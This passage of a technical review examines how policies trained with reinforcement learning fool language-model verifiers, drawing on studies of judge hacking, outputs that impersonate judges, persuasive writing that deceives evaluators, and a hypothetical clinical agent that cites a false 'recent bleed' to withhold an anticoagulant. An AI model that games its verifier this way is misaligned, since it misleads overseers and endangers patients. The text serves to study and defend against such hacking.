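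The same trial would be easy to run on deviation rationales. The policy model writes 16 rationales for each wrong deviation in the labelled set, and the designer counts how often the verifier accepts at least one. If each rationale had an independent 10% chance of acceptance, the verifier would accept at least one in 81% of cases, so a verifier that rejects most single rationales can still be lenient towards an agent that is allowed to keep trying.

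### Better judges and deeper hacking

Zhou's judge began as the same model as the policy. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used separate, fixed judges to study whether a better judge is harder to fool. Wang trained two small policy models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) on school mathematics against judges of different sizes and families, in 12 pairings.

Wang measured a judge's quality by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the results for the smaller policy, which answered 33% of the test questions correctly before training. The last column is the policy's accuracy after 150 training steps.

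| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Policy's accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 9% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 0.759 | 43% → 99% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.762 | 45% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 25% |
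| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 33% |

The higher a judge's AUC, the less the policy tended to fool it eventually, with a correlation of −0.69 across all 12 pairings (confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14). Policies trained against weak judges also lost most of their initial ability. The best judge prevented that loss, but its acceptance of wrong answers still almost tripled.

A good score before training is not enough to choose a verifier. Three judges in the middle of the table accepted 27 or 28% of wrong answers at the start and 76%, 86% and 89% at the end. Wang also looked for a measurement taken before training that would predict better than AUC, but the one that looked best on the first judges did not beat AUC on three new judges.

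Wang's results are some evidence against the view, held by some researchers, that the speed of hacking depends on how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's. The smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a wider ability gap than the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter one, but it fooled its judge about 3.5 times sooner. With 12 pairings, Wang could not formally separate the effects of the gap and the judge's quality. Wang also did not test a judge clearly weaker than the policy, which is the situation a hospital would be in if it trained a strong agent against a cheap verifier.

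In a control, Wang rewarded the policies for correct answers instead of the judge's approval. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the short training recipe could improve its accuracy, but training on the judge's approval had not. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), so its lack of improvement under the judges may be partly due to the recipe, though the recipe does not explain the large losses under the weak judges.

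The answers that fooled the judges were fluent and confident. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted it. Wang examined 220 such answers. The first error was applying the wrong plan to the right numbers in 127 of them, a miscalculation in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. If deviation rationales follow a similar pattern, many of the convincing ones will cite true facts and draw an unwarranted conclusion from them.

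### What happened in medical training

Reward hacking also occurs when the verifier is given the right answer. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to suggest diagnoses from pathology reports, and a larger model compared its suggestions with the true diagnosis. The trained model earned undeserved reward by adding rare diseases to its list in every case and by describing diseases so vaguely that one description matched many of them.

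Hua and colleagues responded with a penalty and a test for vagueness. For many cases, they had a list of diagnoses that doctors had considered and ruled out. If the model's suggestion also matched most of those, the verifier treated it as too vague. A designer could test rationales similarly by attaching each one to the records of several patients whose treatment should follow the guideline. "The risks outweigh the benefits in this patient" would fit nearly all of them, so it should receive no reward.

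The closest medical evidence on open-ended answers comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical questions, each with its own list of criteria. The verifier, which decided which criteria an answer met, was the weak GPT-4o-mini in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in another. A panel of three leading models from different companies also checked the answers but had no influence on the training.

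Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% under the weak verifier and stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong one. The pattern held when they repeated the weak-verifier run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so it is not confined to very small models.

Scores on HealthBench, which was independent of the verifiers and the panel, followed the same pattern. With the weak verifier, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The reward kept rising towards the end of training, so the peak was not visible in the reward. With the strong verifier, the HealthBench score was still improving at the last measurement.

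Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, credited statements the answer never made, or accepted answers that were on topic but missed the precise point. A rationale for patient B could earn credit through all of these mistakes. For example, the criterion "states when the bleed occurred and why it still matters" has two parts, and "recent major bleed" addresses both only vaguely.

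A stronger verifier did not fix gaps in the criteria. In another comparison, judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, but judges asked for an overall opinion preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. If a designer rewards rationales for mentioning bleeding risk, stroke risk and the patient's wishes, the model is likely to mention all three whether or not they apply.

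### Judges that reason for longer

Most of the judges so far answered quickly. A verifier that reasons before deciding might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests, which have no simple answer key. They used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, some with written reasoning and some without.

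After that training, a judge that reasoned scored 89 out of 100 for agreement with the reference judge, and a larger judge that didn't reason scored 88. Despite the similar scores, policies trained against the judges without reasoning earned nearly top marks from those judges while their scores from the reference judge fell. Policies trained against the reasoning judges scored highly with the reference judge too.

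When Liu and colleagues read the outputs behind this apparent success, they found that one policy had learned to write in a way that deceived judges. It did so in all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected. The outputs also deceived GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On a public creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, this 8-billion-parameter policy beat a standard comparison model about 90% of the time and ranked above several much larger systems. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to target the trick did not stop it.

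The other policies did not all reach such high scores, so reasoning judges will not always lead to this outcome. But the result shows the danger of auditing an agent only with a second, stronger language model. The audit scores rose with the training scores, and people found the deception only by reading. Human readers are not a perfect safeguard either. Zhou cites 2025 work by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead human evaluators.

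### A truth check that stays out of training

Zhou could measure the gap because every mathematics question had a known answer that the judge was not shown. This is a held-out truth check, a test of correctness that is neither available to the verifier nor used in training. It does not depend on how convincing an answer sounds, so if the acceptance rate rises and the truth-check score does not, the verifier is overrating the agent.

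Deviations have no answer key, but clinicians can write a partial one by taking a few hundred patients held out of training and labelling each likely action in advance as right, wrong or arguable. A program can then score the agent's actions at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at one stage of training) without further human work. This set should include Patient B, with "withhold the anticoagulant" marked as wrong, and Patient A, marked as arguable and left out of the error rates.

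Such a key covers actions but not rationales, so an agent that makes the right decision and defends it with a false statement would pass. Clinicians have to read the new rationales to catch this, which is the purpose of the audit described below.

The answer key also needs checking. In Wang's study, a program marked each answer by comparing its final number with the known one. Wang reviewed 300 answers that the judge had accepted but the program had marked wrong, and found that 17 were right. Twelve of the 17 came from one pairing, and correcting them lowered that pairing's measured depth of hacking from 0.41 to 0.37. A clinical key will contain more errors than a mathematics key, so clinicians should recheck any case where the verifier's verdict repeatedly differs from the key.

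The check should use new patients and the same settings each time. Wang's training logs showed accuracy rising in 11 of the 12 pairings, but in the four of these that Wang examined more closely, the rise was mostly an effect of random sampling. The policy had become more consistent in giving the answers it already preferred. When Wang asked for its single most likely answer to new questions, accuracy had not detectably changed.

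With 200 patients, if 60% of the agent's actions are right, the margin of error is about 7 points either way. This is precise enough to detect the 24-point rise in acceptance from the earlier example and to show that the agent's decisions did not improve by a similar amount. It is too imprecise to detect small changes between neighbouring checkpoints. If the designer uses the check to choose which checkpoint to keep, the check becomes part of training, and the final result must come from a second set of patients.

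For rewards based on written criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that takes less compute. The policy writes answers when given the criteria, and a program measures how likely the same policy would have been to write them without the criteria. This likelihood rises while the policy is still learning what the criteria require. Under the weak verifiers, it peaked mid-training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, and then levelled off or fell. A designer could use it to decide when to run a full check, but not to identify which rationales are false.

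### Finding the point where hacking begins

If designers know when hacking began, they know which checkpoint to return to. Nobody knows the true moment in ordinary training, so *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, an environment with a deliberately planted weakness. One judge scores each answer normally. A second adds a bonus of 0.5 if it detects a chosen feature, such as self-praise in the answer, and the policy receives only the total score.

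CHERRL defines the onset of hacking as the earliest step at which two signals, each smoothed over five steps, both pass their thresholds. The first signal is the average difference between the total and the normal score, and the second is the share of top-scoring answers that contain the planted feature. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, the researchers tried 12 combinations, with difference thresholds from 0.08 to 0.12 and share thresholds from 15% to 30%. They took the onset step that came up most often and reported the full range alongside it.

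On health questions with a self-praise bonus, onset came at step 460, with a range of only 460 to 466. With a bonus for a reassuring tone, it came at step 68. The slowest change was towards a particular format in a set of general instructions. Its range was steps 301 to 443, so "onset" there means a gradual shift.

Hacking started earlier when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, because training that improved the answers also spread the feature, and the policy came across the bonus sooner. This is a problem for deviation rationales because the phrases used to excuse a bad deviation also appear in good rationales, as "recent major bleed" properly does in Patient A's.

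The damage was visible outside the training scores, on HealthBench, where the original model, Qwen3-4B, scored 42.8. Training with the normal judge alone raised this to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Bonuses for tone and for certain words gave scores of 43.2 and 44.4, which were above the original model's but lost most of the gain from the normal judge alone.

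Wang and colleagues also built a detector, a language-model agent that reads the training log. It gets the questions, criteria, answers and total scores, but not the normal scores or any hint of what the bonus was for. It compares early and late answers, proposes a feature that may have changed, counts how often that feature appears at different training steps, and narrows down when its frequency began to rise sharply.

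The better version of the detector found hacking in all six runs where it had occurred, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off from the reference onset by 20 steps on average. For the self-praise run on health questions, it put the onset at step 454. A simpler monitor, which read a few answers from each of 16 steps without comparing steps, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Running the detector once cost about five cents, so a designer could use it often.

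Planted bonuses make hacking easier to detect than it would be in a clinic. Each run had one weakness, which left visible traces such as a repeated phrase, while a real verifier may have many small weaknesses that interact. The comparison included only runs with hacking, so it cannot show how often false alarms occur. In two other runs the policy never exploited the bonus, probably because it rarely produced the rewarded feature on its own.

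Comparing training steps would still help. If the agent trains repeatedly on the same patients, the number with a recent bleed is fixed. Suppose 10% of its rationales mention a recent bleed on the first pass and 35% do on the fifth. The agent may have become better at noticing bleeds, or it may have learned that the verifier is more likely to accept a rationale that mentions one. Reading the patient records for 30 of those rationales would usually show which.

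### An audit by clinicians

As a final safeguard, clinicians read a random sample of the deviations that the verifier accepted. They apply the same three tests as for the labelled set, again using the chart as it stood at the time. The sample has to be random because reviewers who look only at suspicious cases may find many errors without learning how common they are.

The next table shows how precise the result would be if clinicians found 20% of the sample unjustified. The hours are based on three raters and five minutes per case, as in the earlier labelling estimate.

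| Accepted deviations reviewed | Margin of error (95%) | Clinician time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ± 11 points | 12.5 hours |
| 100 | ± 8 points | 25 hours |
| 200 | ± 5.5 points | 50 hours |
| 400 | ± 4 points | 100 hours |

These margins assume one deviation per patient. If the sample includes ten attempts at the same case, those attempts will tend to be right or wrong together, so the true margin is wider. Even if none of 100 sampled deviations is unjustified, the true share could still be about 3%.

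In the earlier example, where the false-positive rate rose from 0.3 to 0.9, the share of accepted deviations that were unjustified would rise from 17% to 39%. With 200 cases from before training and 200 from after, the 21-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the audit would almost certainly detect it. With 50 cases each, the margin is 17 points and the audit could easily miss it.

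The false-positive rate differs from this share because it also depends on the unjustified deviations that the verifier rejected, so clinicians have to review a separate sample of rejections to estimate it. In the example, after training, the verifier accepts 93% of deviations, of which 39% are unjustified, and rejects 7%, of which 57% are unjustified. Accepted unjustified deviations therefore make up 36% of all deviations and rejected unjustified deviations make up 4%, so the false-positive rate is 36/40, or 0.9.

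Reviewers should not know which cases the verifier accepted or which checkpoint they came from. CHERRL's audit is a good model. Five raters judged 120 answers from before, around and after the onset of hacking, in shuffled order and without seeing the rewards or training steps. All five agreed on 71% of the answers, and at least three agreed on every one. The raters were the paper's authors, and their task was easier than clinicians' would be because they were looking for a known feature.

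Mixing some deviations from before training into every round also helps the designer distinguish a decline in the agent from stricter rating. If the clinicians become stricter over the months, their ratings of the old cases will fall too. "Uncertain" ratings should be reported separately. If clinicians call 30 of 200 accepted deviations unjustified and are uncertain about 20, the unjustified share is between 15% and 25%, before sampling error.

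The designer should decide before training starts which audit result will stop it. With ten audits and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, so the designer should confirm a bad result with a second random sample before acting on it. If the second sample agrees, the designer should return to the last checkpoint that passed and add the rationales that fooled the verifier to its test set. Lowering the reward only for the phrase that clinicians noticed would leave the weakness in place, and the agent would probably find another way to word the same false reason.

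## Having the verifier answer first or hear a critic

If an agent can learn to fool the verifier, the designer can try changing how the verifier judges. The options range from one extra sentence in its instructions to a second model trained to argue against the agent. One of the simpler options has the best results so far, but researchers have tested it mainly on questions with a single right answer.

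### Warnings in the prompt

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions of ten judges. The table shows the average rejection rates on JUPE, their set of image questions, when each answer came with a persuasive explanation.

| Added sentence | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% |
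| Be conservative about accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Determine your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

When shown no explanation, the same judges rejected 40.2% of wrong answers, and none of the sentences brought the rate back close to that level. Asking for conservative verdicts helped most, but mainly because the judges then rejected more answers, both right and wrong. In signal detection terms, calculated from the average rates, the cut-off (c) moved from −0.95 to −0.79, while the ability to tell right from wrong (d') barely changed, from 0.52 to 0.55.

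The effect also depended on the model. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3 12B's rejection rate from 25.8% to 48.5% for wrong answers, but also from 9.8% to 24.8% for right answers. With the same instruction, InternVL3.5-8B accepted slightly more wrong answers.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, found a similar weakness when judges could see an earlier score for the same text. The earlier scores were random numbers below the pass mark, yet they lowered the scores that seven of the eight models gave. The researchers tested a warning to disregard the earlier scores on one combination of model and task, and it did not reduce the effect, although a warning did improve accuracy in a separate classification experiment. If an agent can revise a rejected rationale and resubmit it, the verifier should therefore not see its own earlier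 verdict.

A warning may work better if it names a specific flaw in the evidence. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges whether an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. The judges had summaries of both documents, and sometimes also a line from a record of replacements. For 24 outdated citations, the researchers deleted the replacement from the record, so the line wrongly showed the old standard as in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 from the summaries alone, but only one when it also saw the faulty line.

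Warning the judges that the record was incomplete helped three of the four models recover most of the catches they had lost, though the improvement was not statistically significant for one of the three. Some false alarms also returned. By analogy, telling a clinical verifier to look up the date of any event described as "recent" may help more than telling it to beware of persuasion. The paired test from earlier could check this.

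### Stronger judges and longer reasoning

In the training experiments, a stronger verifier slowed reward hacking but didn't reliably stop it, and it costs more to run. *SUP-MIMIC* (2026) used pairs of intensive-care records, chosen for their contradictory evidence, to test models that diagnose patients. Larger models did better on the basic task, but their robustness to the contradictions improved much less.

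Liu and colleagues found that training with judges set to a higher reasoning effort produced policies that their reference judge scored more highly. Giving detailed criteria to judges that didn't reason did not make up for the lack of reasoning. Running the reasoning judges took as many machines as training the policy, and one of the policies trained against them still learned to deceive judges.

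Writing out their reasoning before giving a verdict did not protect the JUPE judges much either. A plain explanation raised six open models' ratings of wrong answers by 11.5 points on a 100-point scale when they reasoned first, and by 14.1 points when they answered directly. A judge can use its reasoning to follow the candidate's argument instead of working out its own answer.

### Panels that share a blind spot

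Several verifiers could vote, in the hope that one catches what another misses. Zhou tested a strict panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges, which accepted an answer only if all three did. After the policy had trained against the Qwen judge, the panel accepted 55% of the policy's wrong answers in the panel's best run and 65% on average over three runs. In that best run, the strictest judge alone would have accepted 57%, so adding the other two lowered the rate by only two percentage points. If the three judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted 47%.

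Zhou's explanation is that every member responds to the same thing, namely how plausible the answer looks. An invented example shows why this defeats a panel. Suppose half of an agent's false rationales are clumsy and half are smooth, and that each of three verifiers accepts 10% of the clumsy ones and 90% of the smooth ones. Each verifier then accepts 50% overall. Independent errors would let only 12.5% past all three (0.5³), but the true figure is 36.5%, because the smooth rationales usually convince all of them:

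(0.1³ + 0.9³) / 2 = 0.365

The agent then learns through training to write only smooth rationales, and the strict panel accepts 73% of them (0.9³), while a majority vote would accept 97%. Zhou proves that the problem affects every voting rule in which an extra vote to accept can never turn an acceptance into a rejection, as long as all the judges respond to plausibility in this way.

When the panel served as the reward, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a fourth judge, which had no part in the training, rose from 56% to 85%.

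Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information a panel contains. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors and k is the number of judges, then:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine judges with φ = 0.391 are worth 2.18 effective votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a panel of ten judges was worth 3.51 independent ones, and varying the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors.

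Patient B's bleed was six years ago, but three verifiers that read "recent major bleed" in the rationale may all find it convincing. A verifier that had not read the rationale would give a more useful second opinion.

### Committing to an answer first

In commit-first judging, the verifier commits to its own answer before it uses the candidate's answer or rationale. Zhou compared this with weaker instructions on the same math problems, using answers from a policy that had learned to fool the judge.

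| What the judge had to do | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Score the answer it was shown | 89% |
| Solve the problem independently, and reject if uncertain | 71.9% |
| Write down its own answer, and accept only a match | 1.2% |

Each version used the same judge model and let it see the candidate's answer throughout. In the last version, the judge had to write "My answer:" and a result before comparing, which takes little extra computation. The drop from 0.719 to 0.012 was measured on only 128 problems, but hiding the candidate's answer altogether gave almost the same rate on the full test set of 1,319. On that full set, the judge still accepted 97% of the right answers.

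The method works because it limits how a wrong answer can get through. If the verifier's answer does not depend on the candidate's, the two can match on a wrong answer only when the verifier makes the same mistake. The false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed the verifier's own error rate:

FPR ≤ 1 − solve accuracy

Here, solve accuracy is the share of problems the verifier solves correctly, counting only those where the candidate is wrong. Zhou's judge solved about 93% of these problems, so if it had answered independently, it should have accepted at most about 7% of the wrong answers. Even with the instruction to solve independently, the rate was ten times higher, which shows that the candidate's answer influenced the judge's own. A designer can run the same check on any verifier that is supposed to solve cases independently.

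The method also worked in training. Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with a reward that depended on whether the policy's answer matched the judge's own blind solution. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The reward prevented the inflation, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed roughly level.

Having the verifier answer first helps only if it can solve the problem itself. Zhou's trial, with 16 programs per coding problem, measured the gap between the percentage of programs a judge accepted and the percentage that worked. Answering first reduced this gap from 38 to 23 percentage points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

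In the clinic, the verifier would read the patient's record and decide on anticoagulation before seeing the agent's decision or its rationale. For B, it should find a bleed from six years ago and a stable haemoglobin, and write "anticoagulate". The agent's decision to withhold does not match this answer, so the verifier rejects it regardless of the rationale's account of the bleed.

But the protection would be weaker than in mathematics, where a problem has many possible wrong answers and two solvers who both go wrong will often get different ones. That helps to explain why Zhou's judge did so much better than the 7% limit. If the only choices are to treat or to withhold, every mistake the verifier makes about B matches the agent's. A verifier that is wrong about 15% of such patients would accept 15% of the unjustified deviations.

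The agent could still learn to exploit those errors by withholding treatment from the kinds of patient that the verifier gets wrong, even though it could no longer persuade the verifier by changing its wording. The designer should therefore measure the verifier's solve accuracy on the cases where the agent errs, and repeat the measurement during training.

### Why a similar instruction did little on images

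In JUPE, telling the judges to determine their own answer first raised their rejection of wrong answers by only 3.1 points. Gemini 3 Flash gained 6.6 points, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained nothing.

The protocols differed. Cai and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt and allowed the judge to output only a letter from A to D, so it never had to write its own answer or base its verdict on a comparison. Its reasoning was also set to the lowest level available, which left it little room to work out an answer silently. Zhou's commit-first judge had to produce an answer that a program could read, and it could accept only if the answers matched.

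Zhou's instruction to solve independently is a closer comparison, and it also failed. Judges accepted 71.9% of wrong answers under that instruction and 72.5% under JUPE's. The tasks differ too much for the similarity between these figures to mean much, but both experiments suggest that asking judges to be independent is not enough.

The judges' ability probably matters too. The ten JUPE judges could answer only about half of the questions correctly, compared with 93% for Zhou's judge. Even an independent judge that is right about half the time could accept up to about half of the wrong answers, and more if it did worse on the questions the candidate got wrong. Nobody appears to have run JUPE with a written commitment and a required match, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the protocol and how much from the judges' ability.

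A designer should start from the stricter protocol. The verifier should enter its decision on each patient in a separate field, which a program saves before revealing the rationale.

### When several answers are acceptable

Exact matching assumes one right answer, but treatment decisions often have several. Patient A's doctors could reasonably wait or restart the anticoagulant. If the verifier's own answer is to restart, it will reject a defensible decision to wait. This error would often favour the guideline, because a model that has learned mostly from guidelines is likely to answer with what they recommend.

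With the 70% break-even point from the earlier reward example, the agent will learn never to deviate if exact matching rejects more than 30% of justified deviations.

The verifier could instead commit to a list of every action it considers acceptable, and the program would accept any action on that list. For B the list might contain only "anticoagulate", while for A it might contain "restart now" and "wait a week and reassess". This changes the bound, because a wrong action is accepted only if the verifier listed it. A verifier that lists every action would accept every action, so the designer has to test the lists against clinicians' labels for each action.

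Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work and suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric instead. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a related method for comparing summaries of documents. The judge first writes short notes on each summary, citing passages from the source. It cannot change these notes afterwards and must base its scores on them alone. This made the judges' rankings and explanations more stable when the researchers changed misleading labels about who had written each summary.

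A clinical verifier could similarly record the facts for and against anticoagulation, with their dates, before it reads the rationale. It could do this even when there is no single right decision. But the experiment tested misleading labels, and an argument tailored to the patient may be harder to resist than a label.

Commit-first judging also leaves two gaps. The verifier's first answer can't account for a refusal that the patient has just voiced, so the verifier needs some way to change that answer when the rationale supplies a new fact. A match between the verifier's answer and the proposed action, like the clinicians' answer key, checks only the action, so the designer would have to check the claims in the rationale separately.

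### Adding a critic

The most resource-intensive remedy is to add a critic, a second model that reads the agent's decision and argues against it. The verifier then judges after reading both sides.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested adding a critic on programming and logic problems, without any training. The judge was always weaker than the model whose answer it assessed. In three of five model pairings, adding a critic lowered the judge's false-positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, compared with hearing only from the model that gave the answer. The judge rejected about as many right answers with the critic as without. The other two pairings showed no benefit.

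The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairings without a benefit, the judge tended to summarise the critic's view instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a designer can test both conditions on labelled deviations before adding a critic. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough.

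A critic that helps in a fixed test may not help during training, when the agent adapts to it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained the generator and the critic together. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition-style mathematics problems as the generator and argued that the solutions were wrong as the critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge and did not change during training.

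The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the generator, the generator earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with true answers as the reward. The critic added only two points, but that closed about 45% of the gap between having no critic and having true answers. Its effect after the peak matters more, because the designer of a clinical system may have no reliable way to tell when accuracy has peaked. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With the critic, accuracy and the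 quality of the judge's verdicts held steady for much longer.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes still dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. When they weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the generator reply made up for some of the judge's weakness.

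Debate training also needed more steps, because half of each batch trained the critic and the learning rate had to be four times lower. In early experiments, a critic that did not learn alongside the generator worked no better than no critic, so a designer probably cannot avoid the extra training by using a fixed critic.

Clinical systems already use critics, but without this kind of training. In *TumorBoard* (2026), a system for brain tumour care, the critic looks for missing evidence, contraindications and outdated recommendations. The model that made the recommendation must then provide new evidence, lower its confidence, revise the claim or ask for human review. *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (2026) describes a 71-year-old with atrial fibrillation and several other illnesses. The critic flagged the risk of bleeding, and the system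 replaced warfarin with apixaban, another anticoagulant. When the researchers removed the drug information the system had retrieved, the critic no longer flagged this risk. This is one case, but it suggests that a critic needs good evidence.

*CARE* (2026) tested models on clinical cases where subjective and objective evidence conflicted, and found that a method based on a shared rubric was more robust than voting or debate.

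For patient B, a critic with access to the chart could easily reply that the bleed was six years ago and cite the entry, which the verifier could look up. A critic could also find what a rationale leaves out, such as, in one version of patient A's case, the specialist's advice to restart treatment. Requiring a citation for every objection would make it harder for the critic to bluff.

The original version of A's case is harder. The critic gets a higher reward whenever the verifier rejects the agent's decision, so it is also rewarded for arguing successfully against justified deviations. Kenton and colleagues told their critic to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode the instruction. The agent and the critic could both make true points about A's deviation, and the verifier might then reward whichever argued better. Clinicians should therefore review such cases, which should not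 count toward the reward.

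## Checking each claim against the patient's record

Commit-first judging evaluates only the agent's action. Catching false statements in the rationale requires a separate check that compares each claim with the patient's record.

### Splitting a rationale and labelling its claims

The check has four steps.

1. A language model splits the rationale into atomic claims, simple statements that can each be true or false on their own.
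2. A search retrieves the relevant record facts for each claim. A record fact is an entry with a value, a date and an author.
3. A model or a program labels the claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by those facts.
4. A fixed rule combines the labels into a reward.

Suppose the agent gives a longer rationale for withholding the anticoagulant from patient B: "This 78-year-old with atrial fibrillation recently had a major bleed and also takes over-the-counter ibuprofen. The danger of further bleeding outweighs the protection against stroke." Ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely, so mentioning it strengthens the argument.

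| Claim | What the record contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is 78 | Date of birth | Supported |
| The patient has atrial fibrillation | Diagnosis | Supported |
| The patient has had a major bleed | Hospital report | Supported |
| The bleed was recent | The same report, dated six years ago | Contradicted |
| The patient takes non-prescription ibuprofen | Nothing | Not addressed |

The rationale's last sentence is the warrant. No entry could prove or disprove it, so the verifier has to judge it separately.

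The labels need strict definitions. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) instructs a model to check claims against a summary written by the treating clinician. A claim is supported if the summary states or entails it. It is contradicted if the summary gives the opposite finding, a different drug or a different value. Certainty counts too, so presenting a suspected diagnosis as a fact is a contradiction. The model may not fill gaps with its own medical knowledge. This rule matters for the ibuprofen claim because the claim is plausible for a 78-year-old.

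Clinicians also have to define words such as "recent". They might decide that a bleed counts as recent for 90 days. Without a definition, the judge would have to interpret the word each time.

### VeriFact's test on hospital summaries

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, is the most thorough test of this procedure. It checked summaries of hospital stays against patients' notes. The system first uses a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to split every note in the record into simple statements, which it stores in a searchable database. It splits the summary in the same way.

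For each claim in the summary, the system searches the database by meaning and by shared words, and a second model ranks the results. The best version of the system passes the top 50 statements to a judge model, which returns a label and a reason. One summary included the claim that a patient "was intubated due to worsening septic shock". According to the notes, doctors had intubated the patient for a procedure, so the judge labeled the claim "not supported". As with patient B's bleed, the event was real but a detail about it was wrong.

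The test used records of 100 intensive-care patients. Each patient had one summary by a clinician and one by a language model. The researchers split both into atomic claims and, separately, into sentences, which produced 13,290 statements. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label became the reference. If all three differed, other clinicians settled the label. The initial labelling took 25 clinicians 1,618 hours.

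| Statements from model-written summaries | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's best agreement with the final labels |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

Chung and colleagues compare VeriFact's 92.7% with the clinicians' best figure of 88.5%, but these figures are for different kinds of statement. On atomic claims, VeriFact and the clinicians were almost level. Agreeing with a majority label is also easier than agreeing with one other clinician, because a majority label is less affected by individual mistakes. VeriFact therefore seems about as reliable as one clinician on these summaries, but the evidence that it is more reliable is weaker.

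The final version of the study, published in NEJM AI in December 2025, covers 13,070 statements and more judge models, according to the dataset's official page, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026). HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) gives its best agreement as 93.2%.

The high averages depend heavily on statements that were easy to confirm. The model had written its summaries from the same notes that the checker searched, so most of its statements had support. Clinicians agreed far less about errors. On the 3,402 statements that at least one clinician called "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 31 to 34% of the time. Some drop was inevitable, because choosing statements this way selects for disagreement. But agreement would be one third if exactly two of the three clinicians agreed on every statement,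 so all three must rarely have identified the same error.

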